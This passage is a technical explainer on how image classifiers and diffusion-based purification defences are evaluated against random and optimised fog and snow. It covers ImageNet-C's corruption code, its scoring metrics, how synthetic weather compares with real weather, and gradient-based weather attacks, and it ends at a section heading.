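# Testing image classifiers and purification defences against fog and snow

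## Background: norm-bounded attacks, weather corruptions and purification

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Much of the research in this area uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a thousand labels, including toucan and pelican. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, and its pictures are 32 pixels on a side. A classifier that labels clean pictures well can do badly on altered ones. One branch of research on this weakness studies common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow, and the other studies tiny worst-case changes that an attacker computes from the classifier itself. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) still treats the two separately.

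Fog and snow can be either random corruptions or adversarial attacks. A graphics program can add random fog to a photograph without any knowledge of the classifier, or an attacker can design the fog to make a particular classifier mislabel the photograph. In both cases the change is large and obvious, but a person can usually still name the object. Most defences are designed for much smaller changes, so fog and snow can be used to test whether those defences generalise.

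### Adversarial examples and norms

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopt a broad definition of an adversarial example: an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most papers work with something narrower. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write it as three conditions on a classifier $F$, a clean picture $x$ of class $c$ and an altered picture $\hat{x}$:

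$$F(x) = c, \qquad F(\hat{x}) \neq c, \qquad D(x, \hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

In a successful norm-bounded attack, the classifier labels the clean image correctly but mislabels the altered one, and the distance $D$ between the two images is at most $\varepsilon$, the attacker's budget.

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each red, green and blue value of each pixel. The usual distance is an L-p norm of the differences between two such lists:

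$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - \hat{x}_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$, the Lp norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm, the limit as $p$ grows, is the size of the largest change to any single value. If we add 3 to one value in an image with values from 0 to 255, subtract 4 from another and leave the rest alone, the change has an L-infinity size of 4 and an L2 size of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

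The two norms can give very different sizes for the same change when it affects many numbers at once. A CIFAR-10 picture holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Adding 8 to each gives a change with an L-infinity size of 8 and an L2 size of 8 × √3,072, or about 443. Many papers divide all values by 255 first, which makes the same change 0.031 in L-infinity and 1.74 in L2, so anyone comparing budgets across papers has to check the scale.

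A norm-bounded attack stays within such a limit. Part of the appeal is practical. Goodfellow (2018) notes in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability on picture $x$. An attacker who knows the weights can hold them still and adjust the pixels to raise the loss instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argue that projected gradient descent (PGD) is in effect the strongest attack of this type that uses only gradients. For an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

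1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the limit (the "projection"), and return to step 2.

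In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection and $S$ for the set of allowed changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 out of 255, so a pixel value of 100 could end anywhere between 92 and 108. PGD finds a harmful change, but not provably the most harmful one available. To see how much that matters, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concede that isolated points with higher loss might still exist, but restarting PGD is unlikely to find them.

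Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. For each batch of training pictures, the procedure runs PGD against the network's current weights, swaps the clean pictures for the attacked copies, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on those copies. As the weights change, the old attacks go stale, so the procedure makes fresh ones every time. Mądry and colleagues express the aim as a minimum over weights of a maximum over allowed changes:

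$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training lowered its accuracy on clean images to 87.3%, compared with the 95.2% that ordinary training can reach. The designer fixes $S$, the set of allowed perturbations, before training starts, and the procedure does not address changes outside it.

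### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, set two definitions of robustness next to each other. Let $f$ be the classifier and $C$ a set of corruptions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is expected accuracy:

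$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(c(x)) = y\big]\Big]$$

Adversarial robustness is the minimum accuracy over all changes $\delta$ smaller than a budget $b$:

$$\min_{\delta \,:\, \|\delta\|_p < b} \; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich describe these as average-case and worst-case performance. The gap between them can be very wide. If a classifier correctly labels a photograph under ninety-nine of a hundred equally likely fogs, the photograph contributes 0.99 to average accuracy and 0 to worst-case accuracy.

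One detail of the worst-case formula needs care. The minimum stands outside the probability, which read literally means a single change $\delta$ applied to every picture in the test set. PGD does something harsher, since it computes a new change for each picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, accordingly define robust error with the maximum inside the average. Written as accuracy, their definition becomes

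$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the classifier survives every allowed change to that picture and 0 otherwise. "Robust accuracy" in the experiments means this per-picture quantity. Since an attack may miss a change that would have worked, the figure a paper reports is an upper bound on the true one.

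### Small norms and the meaning of a picture

A limit on the norm is a proxy for the requirement that the picture still shows the same thing. The two would be equivalent only if changes were small exactly when they preserved the content, but fog can preserve the content while changing pixel values a lot. A simple, even fog that mixes each pixel with 40% white lowers the object's contrast but leaves it otherwise intact. It turns a dark value of 50 into 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 255 = 132, a change of 82, which is about ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8. For a thumbnail whose values all lie near 50, the L2 size of the change is about 17.8 on the 0-to-1 scale, where the largest possible distance is 55.4.

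Even changes far less noticeable than fog can have large norms. Sharif and colleagues measured slight shifts and rotations of two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, and found L2 distances of at least 15.83 and L-infinity distances of at least 0.87 out of 1. So a change doesn't need a small norm to preserve a picture's meaning.

To test whether it is sufficient, they asked 399 people to label handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 thumbnails. Some participants saw clean images, some saw attacks aimed only at the classifier, and some saw changes of similar size designed to mislead people as well.

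| Limit on the change | Clean pictures | Aimed at the classifier only | Aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

*Average accuracy of human participants in the study by Sharif and colleagues. L0 counts the pixels that differ.*

The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25 out of 255, three times the budget in Mądry's training, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might be impossible to mislead at lower limits. The study therefore doesn't rule out the usual small budgets, but it does rule out the obvious fix of raising the budget until it includes fog. The uniform fog described above needs an L-infinity budget of 0.32, three times the level at which human accuracy fell to 36%. Past 0.5, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker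 can turn any picture into uniform grey. The size of a change also doesn't determine whether it does harm. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) shows a photograph that a person can still label after changes of up to 32 out of 255 per value, slightly more than 0.1.

In an ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is an L2 change of only 19. If that picture has the usual 224 × 224 pixels and values between 0 and 1, the 40% fog over a dark picture of the same size would measure about 125, more than six times as much. A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

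Gilmer and colleagues avoid the problem by describing the attacker's constraint in words. They separate an "indistinguishable" change, which nobody could detect, from a "content-preserving" one, which may be obvious as long as the picture still shows the same particular thing. Their example of a content-preserving change is a pirate altering the video of a pay-per-view boxing match to stream it past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will accept cropping, or a recording of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Fog and snow are also content-preserving, up to a certain severity. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves the highest of ImageNet-C's five severity levels out of its tests because the damage often hides the object, so anyone who claims that a weather effect preserves content has to specify its strength.

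### Purification

Unlike adversarial training, purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the picture first, using a generative model, a network trained to produce new pictures like those in its training data. *NADD* (2026) lists the kinds researchers have tried: generative adversarial networks, autoregressive models, energy-based models and, more recently, diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise step by step. The standard diffusion purifier is DiffPure (Nie, Guo and colleagues, *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, 2022). It adds some noise to the picture, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

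Nie and colleagues expect purification to work on unforeseen attacks because the purifier is trained only on clean images, independently of any attack or classifier. They argue that adversarial training mostly protects against the attack used in training, whereas a purifier has no such attack to overfit to and can be placed in front of an existing classifier without any retraining. *NADD* still calls generalisation to new attacks without retraining "largely unsolved" for adversarial training, and uses this to argue for purifiers.

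The argument is sound for training, but it leaves out an assumption in the method. Nie and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as "a form of small local structures", which a modest amount of noise will remove while preserving the broad layout of the picture. Fog is neither small nor local. A purifier trained without any attacks may still depend on what attacks usually look like, through the amount of noise its designer chooses.

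### Random and optimised fog and snow

Research on fog and snow uses two kinds of test. One adds random fog or snow with a program that takes no account of the classifier. The usual source is ImageNet-C, which draws a different fog cloud for each picture. Accuracy on these pictures estimates average-case performance, or how often a classifier is right in bad weather that no attacker has chosen. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this test is easier for a defender because any procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of pictures, which the defender can sample and train on. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the ImageNet-C corruptions because the benchmark should measure performance on corruptions that are new to the network.

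Fog or snow can be optimised by using gradients to adjust the settings of the program that renders it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks of this kind for the first version of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks outside the usual L-infinity and L2 types. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, who revised the paper under the same title in 2023, give the general form as $x' = A(x, \delta)$, where $A$ renders the weather and $\delta$ holds its adjustable settings. The budget limits $\delta$, so pixel values may still change a lot. This test estimates worst-case accuracy, which is the share of pictures the classifier classifies correctly under every fog or snowfall of the permitted strength.

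Random and optimised weather give different results on the same classifiers. Kaufmann and colleagues found that, before optimisation, their attacks reduced accuracy moderately and models' scores tracked their scores on ImageNet-C. After optimisation, accuracy fell steeply, and the pattern of strong and weak models looked more like that under L-p attacks. Making random weather heavier is no substitute for optimisation. In the examples Kang and colleagues show, the optimised snowflakes are fainter than the random ones but cause more confident errors.

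When a purifier is placed in front of the classifier, the attacker has to optimise against both together, which is called an adaptive attack. This is technically difficult because the gradient must pass back through every denoising step, and an attack that loses the gradient on the way will make the defence look stronger than it is. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that AutoAttack, a widely used suite of norm-bounded attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers for this reason.

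## Testing on random fog and snow with ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at five severities each, which gives 75 altered copies of the validation set. Every classifier labels the same altered pictures. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness, and the other eleven corruptions are kinds of noise, blur and digital damage. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small CIFAR-10 pictures.

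Hendrycks and Dietterich released both the corrupted images and the code that generates them. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the code with the settings for both image sizes. Its developers rewrote the motion blur and let the image size vary.

### How the code draws fog

The code first builds a cloud texture with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for generating random terrain. It works on a grid of numbers, 256 on a side by default, whose opposite edges join, and fills the grid from coarse to fine:

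1. Set one corner of the grid to zero. Because the edges join, this point serves as all four corners.
2. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of the four nearest filled points, which form a diamond around it, plus another random offset.
4. Halve the spacing, shrink the range of the offsets, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until every point has a value.
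5. Shift and scale the grid so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

The early offsets are large and set the broad shape of the cloud, while the late ones add only fine detail. From each round to the next, the range of the offsets shrinks by a factor of the decay squared, where the decay is a setting that depends on severity. At severity 1 the decay is 2, so the range falls to a quarter each time, and by the eighth and final round it is 1/16,384 of its original size. At severity 5 the decay is 1.4 and the final range is still 1/111 of the original, so heavier fog in ImageNet-C is also much grainier.

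The code then crops the texture $p$ to the size of the picture and mixes it in. With pixel values $x$ between 0 and 1, a fog weight $c$, and $m$ for the largest value anywhere in the picture, the result is

$$x' = (x + c\,p)\,\frac{m}{m+c}$$

Adding $c\,p$ brightens the picture wherever the cloud is thick, by the same amount in red, green and blue. The sum can reach $m + c$, so the fraction scales it back to the original range.

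In a picture that contains pure white ($m = 1$), fog of medium density ($p = 0.5$) has a weight of 1.5 at severity 1. It changes a dark pixel of 0.2 to (0.2 + 0.75) × 0.4 = 0.38 and a light pixel of 0.8 to (0.8 + 0.75) × 0.4 = 0.62. The difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.24, which is 40% of the original contrast. At severity 5 the weight is 3 and the scaling factor is 1/4, so the same two pixels become 0.425 and 0.575 and keep 25% of their contrast. On the 0-to-255 scale, severity 1 already moves the dark pixel by 46, nearly six times the usual L-infinity budget of 8.

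Fog reduces the photograph's contrast and also adds contrast of its own. At severity 1, it adds between 0 and 0.6 to pixel values, depending on its thickness, while the photograph itself can vary by at most 0.4. At severity 5, the fog adds between 0 and 0.75, and the photograph can vary by at most 0.25. The fog may therefore be the strongest pattern in the image even at the lowest severity.

The strength of the fog in this formula also depends on the photograph's brightest value. If that value is 0.5, as it might be in a dim picture, severity 1 leaves 0.5/(0.5 + 1.5) = 25% of the contrast, the same as severity 5 leaves in a picture with some white in it.

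### How the code draws snow

Snow takes more steps, and seven settings control them:

1. Draw a random number for every pixel from a bell curve. At severity 1 the curve has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3.
2. Enlarge the middle of this random field, threefold at severity 1, so that single points grow into blobs.
3. Set everything below a threshold (0.5 at severity 1) to zero. The blobs that remain are the flakes.
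4. Blur the flakes along one random direction, which turns them into streaks.
5. Whiten the scene behind them, by blending the photograph with a pale grey version of itself.
6. Add the streaks, add a second copy of them turned by 180 degrees, and cut off any value above 1.

Before the enlargement, about 9% of the random numbers clear the threshold at severity 1 and about 16% at severity 5. With $g$ for the grey value of a pixel, $s$ for the streaks, $s_{180}$ for the turned copy and $a$ for the share of the original scene, the last two steps come to

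$$x' = \min\big(1,\; a\,x + (1-a)\max(x,\; 1.5\,g + 0.5) + s + s_{180}\big)$$

The share $a$ falls from 0.8 at severity 1 to 0.55 at severity 5. For a dark grey pixel of 0.2, the pale version is 1.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8. The blend is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 at severity 1, and 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.47 at severity 5. If a streak adds 0.3, the pixel ends at 0.62 at severity 1 and 0.77 at severity 5.

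Fog reduces all contrast by the same factor and erases nothing completely, whereas snow destroys detail in the bright areas and then covers parts of the rest with streaks. At severity 5, the snow blend changes a grey pixel $g$ to $1.225\,g + 0.225$. This slightly increases the contrast between dark pixels, but it turns every grey above 0.63 pure white before any flakes are added. A grey heron against a dark lake keeps its outline but loses the detail in its lighter feathers. A white dog on a pale carpet may disappear.

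### Corruption error and plain error rates

Hendrycks and Dietterich score a classifier $f$ on a corruption $c$ by adding up its error rates $E$ over the five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an early and fairly weak neural network. The result is the corruption error, or CE:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mCE is the mean over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the harder corruptions from dominating this mean. For example, AlexNet gets 81.9% of foggy pictures wrong on average, but only 56.5% of brightened ones.

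A second score, relative CE, counts only the errors that the corruption adds to those the classifier makes on clean pictures:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

CE values are ratios, but they are easy to misread as error rates. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many robustness papers use as their baseline, has a fog CE of 66 and a snow CE of 78. Multiplying these by AlexNet's average error rates gives ResNet-50's own error rates, which are 0.66 × 81.9% = 54% on foggy pictures and 0.78 × 86.7% = 68% on snowy ones.

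| | Clean | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error | 43.5% | 81.9% | 86.7% |
| ResNet-50, CE | | 66 | 78 |
| ResNet-50, error | 23.9% | 54% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, errors added by the weather | | 30 points | 44 points |
| AlexNet, errors added by the weather | | 38 points | 43 points |
| ResNet-50, relative CE | | 79 | 101 |

*Errors on fog and snow are averages over the five severities. The ResNet-50 error rates and the added errors follow from the published scores.*

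An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76% of clean photographs correctly, 46% of foggy ones and 32% of snowy ones. By relative CE, it is somewhat better than AlexNet in fog and no better in snow. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from the relative scores that robustness to corruption "in itself has barely changed" between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the apparent progress came from higher overall accuracy.

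Relative CE is a little unfair to good classifiers, though. AlexNet starts with 43.5% errors and can lose at most another 56.5 points, while ResNet-50 has 76 points to lose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, offer a better correction. They fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the altered test set from its accuracy on the clean one, and call whatever a model achieves beyond the prediction its effective robustness:

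$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{altered}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

A model on the curve has $\rho = 0$, whatever its accuracy. Correcting for clean accuracy also matters when evaluating defences, because adversarial training lowers it. A defended network can therefore score worse in fog than an undefended one and still be more robust than its clean accuracy would predict.

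### Rules of use

An early version of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, ruled out training on any of the 75 test corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages it, and says researchers who do so should state it clearly. Researchers may train on other distortions, and they can tune their methods on a separate set of four corruptions. The weather corruption in that set is spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens.

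An experiment on a newer benchmark, reported in *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the rule matters. A large classifier labelled 51% of pictures correctly after a distortion that breaks them into bent vertical lines. After further training on pictures with the benchmark's own distortions, its accuracy on this one rose to 94%. A high score on a familiar corruption is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The rule still allows training on distortions that merely resemble the test corruptions. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which some training methods helped on ImageNet-C only because of such a resemblance.

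The official code repository's README, as reproduced by the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, contains two more rules. Researchers should test on the released JPEG files instead of generating new fog and snow, so that everyone's results are based on the same images. Readers should check a method's results on all 15 corruptions, because some methods help on certain corruptions and hurt on others.

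The second rule matters most for weather. Fog makes up one fifteenth of the mCE, so a 15-point drop in fog CE lowers the mean by only one point, and a method that only removes noise can look generally robust. The mean can also obscure gains on noise. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned pictures with a standard denoising filter before classifying them, the mCE of ResNet-50 rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the filter removed fine detail from pictures without noise, which cancelled its gains on the noisy ones. A diffusion purifier is much less crude than that filter, but it can fail in the same way, and the mCE alone would not show on which corruptions it failed.

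### Equal severities and unequal difficulty

Each severity level is only a set of hand-picked settings. The table lists these settings for fog and, for snow, the share of the original scene that remains after whitening.

| Severity | Fog weight and decay, ImageNet-C | Contrast left | Fog weight and decay, CIFAR-10-C | Contrast left | Scene share in snow, ImageNet-C | Scene share in snow, CIFAR-10-C |
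|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 2 | 40% | 0.2, 3 | 83% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2, 2 | 33% | 0.5, 3 | 67% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.5, 1.7 | 29% | 0.75, 2.5 | 57% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 2.5, 1.5 | 29% | 1, 2 | 50% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 3, 1.4 | 25% | 1.5, 1.75 | 40% | 0.55 | 0.80 |

*Settings from the copy of the code in YAMLE. The contrast figures assume a picture whose brightest value is 1.*

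The heaviest fog in CIFAR-10-C has the same weight as the lightest in ImageNet-C. A defence that holds up at severity 5 on CIFAR-10-C has therefore been tested against no more loss of contrast than severity 1 causes on ImageNet-C. The weaker settings are reasonable because small pictures contain less detail, but the severity levels of the two benchmarks aren't equivalent. In the 2018 version of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that robustness on 32 × 32 pictures did not predict robustness on larger ones.

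The steps between severities within one corruption are uneven too. From severity 3 to 4, ImageNet-C fog gets grainier but no denser. In snow, the enlargement factors for severities 1 to 5 are 3, 2, 4, 4.5 and 2.5, so the flakes at severity 5 are smaller than those at severities 3 and 4. Severity levels are also not matched across corruptions, so fog and brightening at severity 3 share only a label. AlexNet's average error is 81.9% on fog and 56.5% on brightening.

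In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) instead used a measure of image similarity to set the severity levels of ten corruptions. They tested three classifiers that base their labels on human-readable concepts. The order of difficulty still changed with the data and the model. On photographs of birds, fog was the mildest corruption for one classifier, and a kind of pixel dropout was the mildest for the other two. On ImageNet, masking patches was the mildest for all three. Difficulty depends on the combination of corruption, images and classifier, so no fixed severity scale can make corruptions equally difficult across all datasets and classifiers.

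### Drawn weather and real weather

The evidence is mixed on whether a good score on synthetic fog predicts a good score in real fog. Taori and colleagues give the best-known reason for doubt. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNet-C's fog and snow, and compared the results with those on seven test sets of unmodified pictures, including newly collected ImageNet-style photographs, objects in unusual settings, and neighbouring video frames. Robustness to synthetic changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. The only intervention that helped on several natural test sets was training on larger and more varied data, and even that did not always help.

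None of those seven test sets is about weather. There is no particular reason why a method that makes a classifier robust to fog should help it recognise a chair lying on its side, so the study is evidence against ImageNet-C as a measure of general robustness but provides little evidence about fog. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) supports the benchmark with a narrower test on 1,000 blurry photographs collected from Flickr. Every type of intervention that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blur. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) finds that the usual selection of corruptions predicts natural robustness poorly, but a better-chosen selection predicts it better.

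The most direct comparison for fog and snow comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All the models were trained on the same collection of street photographs, taken in ordinary weather. Agnihotri and colleagues tested each model on photographs of this kind with severity 3 corruptions from the ImageNet-C programs, and on real photographs of similar streets in fog, snow, rain and darkness. They then measured the correlation between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 is perfect correlation and 0 is none.

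| Drawn corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |

Drawn snow is a good stand-in for real snow by this measure, although Agnihotri and colleagues remark that the two look different to a person. Drawn fog is a poor stand-in for real fog. Squaring the correlations shows that performance on drawn snow accounts for 75% of the variation between models on real snow, while performance on drawn fog accounts for only 12% of the variation on real fog. Drawn frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice crystals laid over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than drawn fog did.

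The correlations don't correct for how accurate each model is on clear pictures. Strong models tend to do better on everything, which raises any such correlation, so the figure for snow may make the benchmark look better than it is. The low figure for fog is harder to dismiss, because the same effect would have raised it too.

The physics of fog suggests a reason. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, draw fog with the standard optical model, in which the clean picture $R$ mixes with atmospheric light $A$ according to the share $t$ of the object's light that reaches the camera:

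$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,\big(1 - t(x)\big), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a position in the picture, $d$ the distance to whatever appears there, and $\beta$ the thickness of the fog. With $\beta$ at 0.03 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and a building 50 metres away keeps 22%. The ImageNet-C formula can be rearranged into the same shape, with $x$ again standing for the pixel's value:

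$$x' = t\,x + (1 - t)\,m\,p, \qquad t = \frac{m}{m+c}$$

In the formula for real fog, the light is roughly even and the loss of contrast grows with distance, whereas in ImageNet-C's formula the loss of contrast is the same everywhere and the light varies in random patches. Where the patches are thin, the synthetic fog darkens the scene. At severity 1, a white pixel with $p = 0$ drops to 0.4, but it would stay white under an even white haze.

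Kar and colleagues' version needs the distance to every point in the scene. Ordinary photographs don't record this, so for ImageNet they estimate it with a separate neural network. To keep their tests comparable with ImageNet-C, they adjust the strength of a corruption until clean and altered pictures are as similar, on average, as they are for the ImageNet-C counterpart.

Distance matters a lot in a street scene but probably less in a typical ImageNet photograph, where one object often fills much of the frame. The weak correlation for fog may therefore overstate the problem for classifiers. But until someone repeats the comparison with classifiers and real foggy photographs, an ImageNet-C fog score is a poor basis for predicting performance in real fog. Physical accuracy matters less when the fog is used only as a large change to the image that leaves the object recognisable.

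### Web-trained models and the best scores

A newer objection is that ImageNet-C was designed for networks trained only on ImageNet, while many current models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures collected from the web. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found similar pictures, in the weather group as well as the others. On a standard measure of the distance between two collections of pictures, ImageNet-C is about 40 from LAION, and their own benchmark, LAION-C, is about 70 from it.

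They then tested 58 models on both benchmarks, with the labels merged into 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. Scores on ImageNet-C levelled off near the top, while scores on LAION-C varied widely. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on LAION-C's distortions, so Li and colleagues don't think modern models have merely memorised those in ImageNet-C.

*LAION-C* replaces ImageNet-C only for some purposes. Its six distortions, including mosaics, stickers and checkerboards of light and dark, are deliberately unlike anything on the web, and none of them is weather. Fog is a poor test of how a model handles unfamiliar distortions if the model has trained on foggy photographs. That training is not a problem when the aim is to find out whether the model can recognise a truck in fog.

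*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) offers some evidence that such experience helps. It compares models trained on real photographs with models trained on computer-generated images, and reports accuracy separately for drawn snow and for Kar and colleagues' distance-dependent fog.

| Model | Clean | Snow | Distance-dependent fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 44.3% | 58.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.5% | 65.4% | 70.2% |
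| DeiT | 84.6% | 69.0% | 71.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.5% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| SynCLR (generated pictures) | 80.5% | 40.4% | 60.5% |

SynCLR is only 4 points behind DINOv2 on clean pictures but 27 points behind in snow and 12 in fog. The paper attributes this to real photographs already containing common corruptions, which generated ones currently lack. The two models also differ in other ways, so the weather in their training pictures can't explain the whole gap. Training on web pictures doesn't guarantee robustness, since CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, falls from 68.3% on clean pictures to 38.2% in snow.

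The best accuracies in this comparison are 69.0% for snow, by DeiT, and 72.9% for fog, by DINOv2. They are a lower bound on what the best models can do in late 2026, because newer and larger models have appeared since and the usual summaries don't report fog and snow separately. Li and colleagues plot ImageNet-C accuracy as a mean over corruptions, and the official leaderboard, which covers only ResNet-50 networks, ranks them by mCE, which also averages over corruptions. The best entry there has an mCE of 53.6%, against 76.7% for the plain network. Even the strongest models in the 2024 table lose about 12 points to fog and 16 to snow, although these corruptions are random and not chosen by an attacker.

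## Testing on fog and snow optimised against the classifier

ImageNet-C tests every classifier on the same fog and snow. The attacks in ImageNet-UA (Kang and colleagues in the first version, Kaufmann and colleagues in the revised one) instead optimise the fog or snowfall to make the classifier being tested mislabel the image.

### Gradients through the weather program

In the revised version, a program $A$ draws weather with settings $\delta$ onto a picture $x$. The attacker can reach every picture in the set

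$$S_x = \{A(x,\delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

and wants the settings that raise the classifier's loss the most. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for them as it does for harmful pixel changes, except that it moves the settings and keeps those within the limit. At each step, the gradient passes from the loss to the pixels and from there, through the drawing program, to the settings. By the chain rule,

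$$\nabla_\delta L = \Big(\frac{\partial A}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x'} L$$

The drawing program therefore has to respond smoothly to its settings. ImageNet-C's snow program does not, because it sets every random number below a threshold to zero. Raising one of those numbers from 0.20 to 0.21 does not change the picture, so the attacker cannot use the gradient to tell whether a flake there would help. Kaufmann and colleagues say they fundamentally changed how the fog and snow programs work to make them differentiable.

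The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the weather settings, not to the pixels, so a permitted change can alter a pixel by far more than the usual L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. For example, with ImageNet-C's fog formula at severity 1, thickening the cloud by 0.5 at one point in a picture that contains pure white brightens the pixel there by 0.3. This is 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly ten times that budget. However, the weather attacker can only produce pictures that the weather program can draw, whereas a pixel attacker can change any pixel value in either direction within its budget.

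In the first version, $\varepsilon$ instead controls the size of the fog or snow distortion, and the optimiser can choose from the same range of settings at every $\varepsilon$. Budgets from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

### How the attacks adjust fog and snow

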